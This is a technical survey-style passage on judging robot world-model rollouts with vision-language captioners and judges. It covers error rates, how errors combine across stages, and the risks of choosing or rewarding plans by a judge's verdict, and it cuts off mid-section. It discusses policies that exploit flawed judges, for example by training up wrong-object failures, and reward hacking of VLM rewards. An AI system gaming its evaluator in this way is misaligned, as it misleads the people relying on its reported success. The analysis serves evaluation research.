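The easiest remedy is a prompt that lists what to look for. *SemComp-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, instructs its judge to check for objects that float without support, rigid objects that bend or melt, and objects that react before anything touches them. The judge must report even brief violations at the edge of the frame. A list like this covers more faults than a general question about realism, but it may also produce more false alarms. Telling the VLM that a clip was generated had that effect.

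### What a "normal" verdict is worth

How much a reader learns from a verdict depends on how common violations are. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that contain one, $s$ the share of those that the VLM detects, and $c$ the share of normal rollouts that it accepts. After a "normal" verdict, the chance that the rollout still contains a violation is

$$P(V \mid \text{"normal"}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)c}.$$

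Suppose 300 of 1,000 rollouts contain a violation. The original LLaVA-NeXT detects 10.0% of violations, so it labels the other 270 "normal". It also labels 98.7% of the 700 normal rollouts "normal", or about 691. This gives 961 "normal" verdicts, of which 270, or 28%, are wrong. A "normal" verdict therefore lowers the chance of a violation only from 30% to 28%.

With TRAVL, the VLM misses only 48 violations and accepts about 401 normal rollouts, so a rollout it calls "normal" now has an 11% chance of containing a violation. But it also flags about 551 rollouts as violations, and 299 of those are normal.

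| VLM | Chance of a violation after "normal" | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, original | 28% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, fine-tuned without new layers | 14% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with TRAVL | 11% | 54% |
| PhyDetEx | 10% | 25% |

PhyDetEx looks much better than TRAVL here, but its figures come from its own test set, so the last row can't be fairly compared with the others.

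These results also depend on the assumed 30% violation rate. DreamTrue's rate of implausible interactions was 6.25% after its second stage of training. At that rate, a "normal" verdict from TRAVL would leave only a 2% chance of a violation, but 88% of its alarms would be false, and people may start to ignore them. As world models improve, the VLM has to be more accurate on normal rollouts for its alarms to remain useful.

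These estimates may be too favourable to TRAVL. The normal clips used to test the VLM were all real, and it may reject more normal clips when they are generated. Decoded frames could also make violations harder to detect.

### The missing warning

Suppose a world model predicts that a cup will rise beside the gripper without being touched. Someone watching the decoded frames can see that the prediction has failed and disregard it. But if the captioner writes "the gripper lifts the cup", the text looks like the caption of a sound prediction. A person who reads only the text has no sign of the failure, so they may be worse off than someone who watches the clip.

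Ordinary captions may leave out more violations than the results above suggest, because the benchmarks used questions about plausibility, whereas a captioner is usually asked only what happens. A developer can ask the VLM about plausibility separately and show the frames beside the text, especially when the VLM reports a problem.

A caption that replaces an impossible event with a familiar one may still match the real outcome by luck, since a real bottle does fill when someone pours water into it. But the caption gives a wrong forecast when the familiar outcome doesn't occur, for instance when the real gripper misses the cup.

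Even a perfect detector of impossible events would not catch every bad prediction. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) examined generated robot clips that began with the same image and action but had different descriptions of an object's physical properties. Of the 47 clips that people rated as plausible when the property could not be seen, 34 did not follow the description. For example, a clip of a robot easily lifting a cup may look normal even if the description says the cup is too heavy to lift.

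## How the errors of the stages combine

A caption can be wrong because the world model predicted the wrong future, the decoder rendered it badly, or the captioner misinterpreted the frames. The total error rate is hard to calculate from the stages' separate error rates, because one error can hide another and the same moments of a task are difficult at every stage. The FOREWARN experiment by Wu and colleagues tested the whole chain on a real robot, comparing a captioner that takes frames as input with a VLM that takes latent states directly.

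### The FOREWARN experiment

In one task, a robot arm had to grasp a cup, either by the handle or by the rim with a finger inside. In the other, it had to pick up a bag of chips, either by the edge or by squeezing the middle. For each task, the team trained a DreamerV3 world model on 300 recorded trajectories, including failures. The model predicts 64 latent states, or about four seconds of motion, from the current camera images and a planned movement. The team used the most likely prediction at each step and kept every fourth state, which left 16.

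GPT-4o served as the captioner, without any special training. It received 16 images and a prompt that told it to watch where the gripper touched the object. The direct reader was an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. The team replaced its image encoder with the world model and fine-tuned it on handwritten descriptions of recorded attempts. Team members then judged whether each new description matched what the robot had really done:

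| VLM | Input | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Recorded frames | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | Decoded predictions | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Latent states of the recorded future | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Predicted latent states | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Current image and planned actions, no prediction | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

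The paper gives 30 test rollouts per task in the text but 50 in the table's caption. With 30 per task, a three-point difference in the average is about two rollouts out of 60, so small differences in the table mean little.

### What the table shows

The latent reader scored 3 points lower with a predicted future than with the recorded one. GPT-4o scored 17 points lower with decoded predictions than with recorded frames, but that drop includes the decoder's errors as well as the world model's.

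The 14-point difference measures the loss from decoding only if prediction errors hurt both readers equally, which is doubtful. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the latent reader on predicted states paired with descriptions of what actually happened. Unlike GPT-4o, the latent reader could therefore learn to compensate for the world model's regular errors, as a decoder trained on predicted states can.

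The 3 points may therefore understate how often the predictions were wrong. In a separate analysis of each component, the team rated the world model as correct 78% of the time and named its imprecise predictions as the main cause of the system's failures. On the cup task, the world model was correct 80% of the time and the descriptions were correct 90% of the time. If the team compared both with the real outcome, some descriptions must have been right when the prediction was wrong.

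The latent reader led GPT-4o by 47 points with predicted futures and by 33 with recorded ones, so most of the gap would remain even with a perfect world model and a perfect decoder. In one attempt at the bag task, GPT-4o wrote that the robot was holding the edge of the bag when it was holding the middle, and it made this mistake with both the recorded and the decoded frames.

The last row of the table shows that fine-tuning alone does not explain the latent reader's accuracy. The team fine-tuned the original Llama model on the same descriptions but gave it only the current image and the planned actions as text, with no prediction, and it scored 0.37. GPT-4o scored 0.35 with the decoded predictions, so the complete captioning chain did no better than a fine-tuned model without predictions.

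The size of the measured loss also depends on the measure. GPT-4o rated how similar each description was to the correct one, and decoded predictions lowered the captioner's score by only 6 points (from 0.64 to 0.58), compared with 17 in the human check. "The robot grasps the cup by the handle" and "the robot grasps the cup by the rim" are nearly the same sentence, so a caption that confuses the two still gets a high similarity score. A developer who relies on such scores can easily miss that the captions have lost the detail that matters most.

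### The missing experiment

The comparison is confounded because GPT-4o, unlike the other model, was not trained on the task. It is also an older model, and newer VLMs interpret ordinary robot footage somewhat better. The table therefore can't show whether the decoded frames lacked the information or GPT-4o missed it.

In theory, the frames have no advantage. A decoder without randomness computes each frame from the latent state, so the frame cannot contain anything about the outcome $y$ that the latent state lacks:

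$$I(\hat x;\, y) \le I(\hat z;\, y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Frames have the advantage that an off-the-shelf VLM can read them, but this advantage mostly disappears once a team has trained a latent reader.

To separate the stages, someone would have to fine-tune a captioner on frames, using the same handwritten descriptions, and test it on three inputs:

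| Input | GPT-4o in FOREWARN | Captioner fine-tuned on frames |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded frames | 0.52 | not tested |
| Recorded frames, encoded and then decoded | not tested | not tested |
| Decoded predictions | 0.35 | not tested |

The drop from the first row to the second would measure the error added by decoding, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the error added by prediction. If the fine-tuned captioner reached about 0.8 on decoded predictions, the frames would contain nearly everything the latent reader used, and GPT-4o would have been the main source of error. If it stayed near 0.4, the main source would probably be the decoder.

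Nobody appears to have published this experiment. A captioner trained on decoded predictions paired with real outcomes could learn to correct the world model, as the latent reader probably did. Its captions would then be better forecasts but worse descriptions of the frames. Training it on labels that describe what the decoded frames show would avoid this.

Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran roughly half of this experiment in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*. They fine-tuned a small part of PaliGemma 2 on 32,453 short clips of real play from the video game Bleeding Edge, training it to answer questions about what a character was doing and which character it was. Without this training, PaliGemma models answered at most 29.7% of the action questions correctly. The fine-tuned model answered more than 80% of them correctly in every question format, even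 from two frames.

The team then gave the fine-tuned VLM rollouts from WHAM, a world model of the same game, and asked people to rate its answers. On the game map it had trained on, it scored 75% for actions and 90% for characters. Its action scores on six other maps ranged from 66% to 83%. Because the ratings allowed for partly correct answers, these scores can't be directly compared with those for real clips. Still, a captioner trained on real frames evidently remains useful on generated ones.

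The VLM did markedly worse on rollouts from a smaller version of WHAM, which produces frames of 128 by 128 pixels, and Hendriksen and colleagues think the low resolution is the likely reason. FOREWARN's world model uses images of 64 by 64 pixels, so fine-tuning might help less there. The raters compared the VLM's answers with the generated clips, not with real outcomes, so if WHAM predicted the wrong action and the VLM described it accurately, the answer counted as correct.

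### A formula for the whole chain

A simple formula can show how the stages combine. Let $r$ be the share of rollouts whose decoded frames show the real event as clearly as recorded frames would. Let $c$ be the captioner's accuracy on those rollouts, and $g$ the share of the remaining rollouts for which it writes the correct description anyway. The accuracy of the chain is then

$$A = r\,c + (1-r)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{A-g}{c-g}.$$

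For GPT-4o in FOREWARN, $A$ is 0.35. Its accuracy on recorded frames, 0.52, can serve as an estimate of $c$. If it never guessed right on bad frames, $r$ is 0.67, so two thirds of the rollouts were as good as real footage. If it guessed right on bad frames a fifth of the time, $r$ falls to 0.47.

The rate of lucky guesses could have been even higher. GPT-4o's prompt mentioned the three main outcomes of grasping the cup: the robot takes the handle, takes the rim or fails. If these were equally common, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and with $g = 1/3$ the formula gives an $r$ of only 0.09. GPT-4o's accuracy on decoded cup rollouts was 0.36, barely above a third. The results are therefore consistent with most of the decoded frames being fine, but also with GPT-4o getting almost no useful information from them.

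A developer can narrow this down by measuring $g$. One way is to give the captioner frames from a different rollout of the same task and count how often its description happens to match the original one. In FOREWARN, this would have shown how much of the 0.35 came from guessing.

The value of $r$ also limits what a better captioner can achieve. With $r = 0.67$ and no lucky guesses, a captioner that never misread a good frame would reach 67%, well below the latent reader's 82%. A better captioner might exceed this limit by correctly interpreting some frames that GPT-4o couldn't.

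Conversely, frames that look right to a person may still be hard for a VLM. Suppose the world model's 78% figure came from people looking at decoded frames, which the paper does not specify. If GPT-4o had been as accurate on the frames judged correct as on recorded ones, it would have been right in at least $0.78 \times 0.52 \approx 41\%$ of cases. It was right in 35%, either because the decoded frames were harder for it to interpret or because of chance in a small sample.

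### Why the stage accuracies cannot be multiplied

Another way to estimate a chain's reliability, multiplying the accuracies of its stages, can be far off. When Wu and colleagues used the latent reader to predict whether a planned movement would succeed, the world model was correct 78% of the time, the descriptions 80% and the reasoning from description to verdict 93%. The product is 58%, yet 83% of the final verdicts were correct.

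A wrong caption can still lead to the right verdict. In the cup task, the robot was supposed to serve a guest, so only a grip on the handle counted as a success. If the robot grips the rim but the caption describes the gripper missing the cup, the verdict is still "failure", which is correct. Verdict accuracy can therefore make captions look more reliable than they are.

#### Errors that occur together

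Multiplying the stages' accuracies assumes that they fail independently, but contact makes every stage more likely to fail. World models are trained on few missed grasps, decoders render the gap between finger and handle in very few pixels, and captioners are weakest when the outcome depends on contact. *ThinkJEPA* (2026) argues that the captioners' weakness comes partly from language itself, because a VLM has to compress contact, precise paths and fast motion into a form that suits words.

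Consider 100 imagined rollouts of a robot and a cup. In 50 of them, the arm only moves towards the cup, and in the other 50 it grips the handle. The following rates are invented, and lucky guesses are left out:

| Rollouts | Good frames | Captioner's accuracy on good frames | Correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 approaches | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 50 grips | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Simple average | 75% | 70% | 58% |

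Multiplying the two averages gives 53%, slightly below the true total of 58%, because the two kinds of error often fall on the same rollouts and a caption with both errors counts as wrong only once. But for the grips, where a person most needs the caption, the true figure is 25%, less than half the multiplied estimate.

This also affects the formula in the previous part. Good frames come mostly from easy rollouts, so the captioner is more accurate on them than its average on recorded footage. In the example, it is right on 77% of the rollouts with good frames, while its average is 70%. Using 70% for $c$ would give an estimate that 82% of the rollouts had good frames, when only 75% did. The estimate of 0.67 for FOREWARN may be too high for the same reason.

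#### Errors that the captioner repairs

A captioner can describe a badly decoded frame correctly by guessing what usually happens. Suppose a robot takes the cup by the handle in 90 of 100 rollouts and by the rim in the other 10, and the decoder smears the handle in every frame. A captioner that always writes "the gripper lifts the cup by the handle" will be right 90% of the time. Here $g$ is 0.9, far higher than GPT-4o's accuracy on clear footage.

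But all ten grips on the rim are described wrongly, and those are the ones someone serving a guest would want to stop. The 90% reflects the robot's habits more than the quality of the chain. Wu and colleagues' demonstrations of the cup task were split evenly between handle and rim, so this kind of guess would have been right less often in their experiment. The same decoder and captioner could score much better on a robot with stronger habits.

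#### Errors that the captioner hides

The captioner's expectations can also hide a false prediction. For example, a decoded prediction may show a cup rising untouched beside the gripper, and the captioner may write "the gripper lifts the cup". If the real gripper then misses the cup, both the world model and the captioner have made a mistake.

Replacing the captioner with a perfect one would not make the caption match the outcome, because the prediction itself is wrong. The perfect captioner would write "the cup rises without being touched", while the real cup stays on the table. A test that compares captions only with outcomes would show no improvement, even though the reader could tell from the new caption that the prediction has failed.

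Improving the world model alone might not help either. The frames would then show the gripper missing the cup, but a captioner biased toward successful grasps might still describe the gripper lifting it. If the caption becomes correct only when both stages improve, a developer who replaces one stage at a time will wrongly conclude that neither was at fault. Replacing both together would reveal the problem, and so would checking each caption against both the frames and the outcome.

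### Predicted frames against direct answers

Berg and colleagues compared answers read from generated frames with direct answers, and avoided part of FOREWARN's confound. Their Semantic World Model answers questions about the future from the current image and the planned actions. As a baseline, they trained a video diffusion model to generate the future frame for the same actions. They then asked the Semantic World Model the questions about that frame, with all actions set to zero so that it would answer about the frame as shown. Both routes thus used the same trained model to answer the questions, although it had learned from the simulator's images rather than generated ones.

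A planner used the answers to improve the actions proposed by an existing policy. Each task had 50 trials, and the figures below are average success rates:

| Tasks | Policy alone | With predicted frames | With direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks together (5 tasks) | 14% | 45% | 82% |
| Stacking cubes (3 tasks) | 45% | 47% | 76% |
| Pushing, new colours (2 tasks) | 54% | 61% | 82% |
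| Stacking, new background (2 tasks) | 56% | 39% | 71% |

The predicted frames helped greatly with pushing but barely with stacking, which requires a firm grip. They made stacking worse when the background was unfamiliar. Berg and colleagues argue that generated frames often miss details of contact, and these results fit that explanation.

However, the two routes searched for actions differently. Generating frames is slow, so the planner that used them tried only 16 action sequences in each of ten rounds. The planner that used direct answers could calculate how to change the actions to make the desired answer more likely. This difference probably matters more for stacking, where each action has five components instead of two and 16 samples cover a smaller share of the possibilities.

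The experiment also measured task success rather than answer accuracy. The Semantic World Model answered 93% of questions about the future correctly in the pushing environment and 97% in the stacking environment. Berg and colleagues report no such figures for answers based on predicted frames. Testing both routes on the same questions about the same planned actions would show how much predicting frames reduces accuracy, without the complications of planning.

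*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) presents DILLO, a system that uses no imagined rollout. A small language model receives the robot policy's latent state and planned actions, and writes a short description of the outcome followed by a verdict. It learned from descriptions by a VLM that had access to the true outcome in a simulator. Pappa and colleagues hypothesise that the latent state and planned actions contain about as much information about the outcome as a full record of what happened.

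To test this, they compared DILLO with a captioner of the same size that knew the true outcome. The captioner, Gemma 3 4B, received images and coordinates from before and after the movement, along with three worked examples. The team then checked whether each description gave the right directions of movement, such as left or right and towards or away from the object:

| Task | DILLO | Captioner that knew the outcome |
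|---|---|---|
| Kicking a ball into a goal | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Sweeping an object into a target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The drawer result more likely reflects a weak captioner, since the captioner got many directions wrong even though its input contained the answer. Pappa and colleagues instead treat the result as evidence that the latent state is a better basis for prediction than the future image, but the captioner did better than DILLO on the other two tasks, which counts against that hypothesis. The captioner also did better on all five sets of tasks from another simulator, LIBERO, but the paper prints identical LIBERO figures for two different measures, so the figures for at least one measure are probably wrong.

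DILLO beat the captioner on all three tasks in the table on a second measure, for which a language model counted how many facts from a reference description appeared in each text. But this measure favours DILLO, because the VLM that wrote the reference descriptions was also the teacher DILLO was trained to write like.

DILLO's verdicts raise a similar problem. The paper reports an accuracy of 91.4%, averaged over the three tasks in the table, and the average for LIBERO is about 87%. These scores again measure agreement with the teacher's labels. When people judged 60 LIBERO episodes, they agreed with those labels only 69.5% of the time, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the verdicts are right.

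Pappa and colleagues also claim that DILLO is faster. It takes 0.26 or 0.38 seconds per decision, depending on the size of its language model, compared with 3.7 seconds for FOREWARN. FOREWARN's world model takes 0.1 seconds, writing six descriptions takes 1.3, and comparing them takes 2.3. Pappa and colleagues attribute the delay to visual simulation, but FOREWARN decodes no frames when it chooses an action. DILLO is faster mainly because it uses a smaller language model and needs no separate step to compare the candidates.

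Wu and colleagues' timings are better evidence that pictures slow a VLM down. The version of Llama that received camera images took 19.7 seconds to write the six descriptions, while the latent reader took 1.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to an image taking up one token per patch, while a latent state takes up one token in total.

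## What happens when the descriptions are used to choose or reward plans

FOREWARN describes several candidate movements so that it can choose one. Other systems use a VLM's judgements to compare policies or train them. Random captioning errors matter less when policies are compared over hundreds of rollouts, because the errors largely average out. Choosing the rollout with the best description favours rollouts that the captioner has overrated, and training a policy to earn good descriptions can make such rollouts more common.

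### Averaging over many rollouts

Jeon and colleagues use averages in RoboWorld, their test of eight robot policies. They generated 4,186 rollouts, about 520 per policy. Each rollout started from the opening images of an episode in RoboArena, a real-robot leaderboard built from people's comparisons.

GPT-4o received one frame per second, in two batches of 15 frames. It scored each batch from 0 to 5, and the higher score became the final score. Each frame combined two fixed camera views with one from the robot's wrist. GPT-4o was prompted to judge progress from the fixed views and to use the wrist view only to look for world-model failures, which are most visible there.

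| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the target but does not finish, or the world model fails after contact |
| 3 | The world model fails at the moment of contact |
| 2 | The robot approaches the target |
| 1 | The world model fails during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

GPT-4o's average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's still had one of 0.944. Individual scores were less reliable. On about 100 rollouts that people also scored, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher on average, and it sometimes reported success or near-success when the scene had hardly changed. Counting the higher of two batch scores for each rollout may contribute to these inflated scores. If GPT-4o wrongly reported success for 10% of batches, independently, 19% of failed rollouts would receive at least one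 false 5.

Unreliable verdicts can still produce a correct ranking. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60% of its rollouts and policy B in 40%, and the judge has the error rates that Wu and Gao measured for GPT-5 on real clips, recognising 66% of successes and accepting 10% of failures. It will mark 43.6% of A's rollouts and 32.4% of B's as successes. If a developer compares one rollout of each, A will get the better verdict 29% of the time and B 18%, with ties otherwise. With 500 rollouts each, the 11-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so the order will almost never reverse.

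This works as long as the judge has the same error rates for both policies, as it does here, and accepts successes more often than failures. The better policy then always has the higher expected score. But suppose B often fails by holding the cup just above the shelf without letting go, and the judge accepts 35% of B's failures. B's reported rate rises to 47.4%, above A's 43.6%, and more rollouts would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

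The world model can also bias comparisons between policies. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of the WorldGym paper, reports that its method underestimated success for actions like those in the world model's training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. The method still ranked the policies correctly, presumably because their real differences were larger than the bias.

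RoboWorld's eight policies may also have been easy to tell apart. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to move the starting scenes to places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft, and the scores still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The ranking is evidently robust, but a developer comparing two versions of the same policy has to detect a much smaller difference, which a modest bias could reverse.

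### Choosing the best-described rollout

A planner that carries out only the top-scoring rollout can't average away the captioning errors that helped it win.

The danger is greatest when none of the candidates is good. Suppose a policy proposes ten movements that would all miss the cup, and the judge accepts 10% of failures, independently of each other. The chance that it accepts at least one is

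$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

With thirty candidates, there is a 96% chance that at least one bad movement gets a favourable caption. The robot would then carry out that movement when it should have stopped.

Even a judge that is nearly always right can do harm if it has enough candidates to choose from. Suppose 20% of candidate movements would lift the cup. In another 1%, the gripper closes in front of the cup and only appears to hold it from the camera's position. The judge gives these deceptive candidates its highest score but judges all the others correctly. Its false-positive rate is then just 1.25%, because it accepts one failure in 80. With $N$ candidates, the chance that the chosen movement really lifts the cup is

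$$0.99^N - 0.79^N.$$

The first term is the chance that no candidate is deceptive. The second removes the cases in which no candidate is good either.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen movement lifts the cup |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 13 | 83% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

Considering more candidate movements helps up to about 14, because a larger set is more likely to include a good one. Beyond that, adding candidates mostly raises the chance of choosing a movement that seems good but isn't.

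The decline depends on the assumption that the judge scores deceptive movements above real successes. If it scored them equally and picked at random among the top candidates, about one in 21 accepted choices would be wrong, however many candidates there were.

Some judges score a particular kind of failure above success. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes CriticHack, a study of Robometer, a model trained to score robot videos. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 81% of the time. When the failure was that the robot had handled the wrong object, Robometer scored the success higher only 37% of the time. A planner that used these scores to choose among many rollouts would tend to pick ones in which the robot handles the wrong object.

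In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge used for ranking needs only good average accuracy, because the candidates are generated without access to its scores. A judge used as a training reward has to meet a stricter standard, because the policy will find any type of rollout that the judge consistently overrates. Their argument fits RoboWorld's averages well, but it fits less well when a planner picks one rollout from a hundred, because the planner may pick one that the judge overrated even if none was designed to fool it.

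### Rewarding a policy for good verdicts

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy on a VLM's judgments of generated video. The policy had already learned from human demonstrations. For each starting image and instruction, it produced eight rollouts of up to 40 steps in WorldGym. GPT-4o wrote two or three sentences of reasoning about each rollout and then gave it a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

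The training method compares each reward $r_k$ with the others in its group of eight:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. When four of the eight rollouts succeed, each success gets an $A_k$ of about 0.9. A lone success gets about 2.5, so it has a much larger effect.

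That is useful if the lone success is real. But on a task the policy can't yet do, every reported success is an error. The system discards any group whose eight rewards are all equal, so a group of failures that GPT-4o judges correctly has no effect on training. With a false-positive rate of 10%, about 57% of all-failure groups would contain a false success, and the policy would learn only from those. The method is therefore safer for tasks the policy already sometimes completes.

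Sharma and colleagues tested the trained policy on real robots, with 50 trials per task. They compared it with the original policy and with one trained in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator:

| Task | Original policy | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
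| Put the eggplant into the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The policy's training in WorldGym did not include these four tasks. GPT-4o's verdicts were evidently accurate enough for the policy to learn something useful from them. The trials took place on real robots, so the improvement can't come from exploiting errors in GPT-4o's verdicts or in the world model.

Some of the paper's other results lack this safeguard. Training with extra objects in the scene, new instructions or additional tasks raised the success rate from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but the team measured these rates in WorldGym with a VLM as judge. A policy that had learned to exploit WorldGym or the VLM could produce the same increase. Sharma and colleagues list VLM hallucination as a limitation and leave to future work the prevention of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing the task.

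In their prompt, they tell GPT-4o that the frames come from a video model and "may contain some artifacts due to the video model capacity", but they do not explain how to treat an artefact. GPT-4o could reasonably ignore a cup's flickering during a good grasp, but it could also ignore the fact that a cup rose without being touched. Alzayer and colleagues' instructions to Gemini avoid this ambiguity by listing artefacts that must not count towards success.

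#### How much the judge matters

Li and colleagues' survey reports an experiment in which real robots learned from different sources of reward. On a pick-and-place task, the starting policy succeeded 5% of the time. Training raised this to 75% with human rewards, 50% with RoboReward (a VLM fine-tuned to score robot videos) and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On a drawer-opening task, success rose from 10% to 90% with human rewards, 80% with RoboReward and 45% with Gemini. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether a policy becomes useful or barely improves. These judges watched camera footage, so the experiment does not show how well they would score generated frames.

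Training a policy against a flawed judge can also increase the failures that the judge scores too highly. In CriticHack, the learned reward model tended to overrate wrong-object failures. Training on it raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, those failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was not a significant increase.

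#### Failures that the judge overlooks

A judge's blind spots can become more important even when nobody trains against it. In a study described in Li and colleagues' survey, a simulated robot had to place an object on a tray, and in some failures it left the object hovering instead of resting on the tray. The researchers improved the robot's controller using only successes confirmed by the simulator, and they kept the VLM judge the same.

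| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovering failures that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an accepted hovering failure | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The better controller made far fewer mistakes, but the judge missed a larger share of them. More of the hovering objects now hung below the rim of the tray, and in a separate test the judge had accepted 148 of 160 such cases.

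The judge's success verdicts were more reliable overall with the new controller, because real successes were much more common. But the judge became worse at detecting hovering objects. It caught only half of these failures, while a developer who had measured its error rate on the old controller would have expected it to catch about two thirds.

False verdicts can also spread through a system's memory. In SEAR, a benchmark where coding agents practise simulated robot tasks, one agent built its own success detector and calibrated it on sixteen episodes. According to the survey, the detector then marked 699 rollouts as successes, 91% of them wrongly. Each false success ended an attempt early, and the agent saved it as a fact. The agent scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

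### A separate verdict on the video

A developer can ask the judge separately whether the robot succeeded and whether the video is believable. RoboWorld offers some evidence for doing so. When Jeon and colleagues let GPT-4o use the artefact-prone wrist view to judge success as well, the rank correlation with the real leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862. With a simple success-or-failure score, it was 0.922. With only eight policies, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.024, so the drop from 0.970 to 0.922 is equivalent to about two swaps.

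RoboWorld still combines both answers in one number. A score of 4 can mean that the robot dropped the cup or that the cup melted in its grip. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, use a scale on which each level has one meaning:

| Score | Outcome matches the real robot's | Video is accurate and stable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | No | No |

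Wan and colleagues built long episodes from 324,000 short generated segments. Three people scored each episode independently, and a fourth checked random samples. The team then fine-tuned a VLM to reproduce these ratings. Averaging the scores loses the distinction again, since 1.5 could come from equal numbers of 3s and 0s or of 2s and 1s. Storing the two answers in separate fields avoids this.

A planner can use the answer about the video to reject a rollout that shows a success but looks wrong. A strict judge is attractive for selection because rejecting a good rollout by mistake usually does little harm, as the planner can choose another. In one study described in Li and colleagues' survey, rewriting a judge's instructions reduced its false-positive rate from 26.1% to zero on a set of demonstration clips, but the judge then accepted only 68.8% of the successes. If three of ten candidates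 are good and the errors are independent, such a judge will accept at least one of the good ones 97% of the time.

The same strictness can be harmful when an alarm interrupts a robot that is already moving. The survey reports that on one set of simulated tasks, even with a detector that caught every failure instantly, the harm from unnecessary restarts outweighed the detector's benefit once the false alarm rate exceeded 2% to 3%.

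### Human checks on a sample

The judge's average score can be corrected by having people score a random sample of the same rollouts. If the judge averages 3.2 over all rollouts and scores the sample one point higher on average than people do, the corrected average is 2.2. Each policy needs its own sample because the judge may overrate one policy more than another, and subtracting the same amount from every policy's average wouldn't change their ranking.

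The sample should consist of generated rollouts. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which GE-Sim 2.0's developers gave the same judge recorded and generated video of the same tasks. GE-Sim 2.0 is another world model. The judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two types of video, which the developers attribute to artefacts.

People should check the rollouts that a planner chose, since these are the most likely to contain errors that make a plan look better than it is. If 30 chosen rollouts contain no false successes, the true rate of false successes could still be as high as about 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 rollouts with no false successes. When the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, people also need to repeat the check, because the policy's failures change as it learns.

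Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In one study cited by Li and colleagues, three people reviewed 30 model-generated simulated tasks, and their acceptance rates were 80%, 63% and 41%. Clear written criteria and more than one reviewer per rollout would make such disagreements visible.

### A second judge that takes no part in the choice

Wan and colleagues propose testing a trained policy with a panel of judges that had no role in its training. The panel and the training judge both score rollouts from the start and the end of training. The share of the improvement that the panel confirms is

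$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training judge}}}.$$

Suppose the success rate rises from 40% to 70% when scored by the training judge, but from 38% to 50% when scored by the panel. The panel's 12-point gain is only 40% of the training judge's 30-point gain, so most of the apparent improvement may come from satisfying the training judge. Wan and colleagues cite work on language models in which a weak judge's scores showed gains that an independent panel's scores did not, and the gap widened as training continued. They note that nobody has yet measured how far a robot policy can exploit a learned judge in this way.

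A second judge can check a planner's choices in the same way. If it rejects many of the rollouts the first judge chose, they were probably chosen because of the first judge's errors. Once a developer also uses the second judge to choose rollouts, it no longer provides an independent check.

A second judge helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each accept 10% of failures independently, both will accept only 1%. But if the second accepts 80% of the failures the first accepts, both will accept 8%, which is little better than using the first alone. VLMs from different companies may share many errors because they learned from similar footage. GPT-4o and Gemini gave similar rankings in RoboWorld, but this does not show whether they accepted the same failed rollouts.

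All the judges on such a panel also receive the same generated frames, so they may all approve a movement that succeeds only in the world model. Detecting that error requires trying some of the chosen movements on a robot, as Sharma and colleagues did with their trained policy.

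## What the text can and cannot say about the plan

Running the robot shows whether a caption predicted the outcome correctly, but not whether it described the agent's plan. Someone who stops a robot arm after reading "the gripper lifts the cup by the handle" assumes that the caption reflects the agent's latent plan. This is true only if the caption preserves the relevant part of the plan, and that part explains the action only if the agent uses it when choosing what to do.

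### How much of the plan can reach the text

Suppose the decoder and captioner are fixed, and the captioner receives only the decoded frames and a standard prompt. The caption $T$ then depends on the latent states $\hat z$ only through the frames $\hat x$. In this situation, a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(\hat z;\, T) \le I(\hat z;\, \hat x).$$

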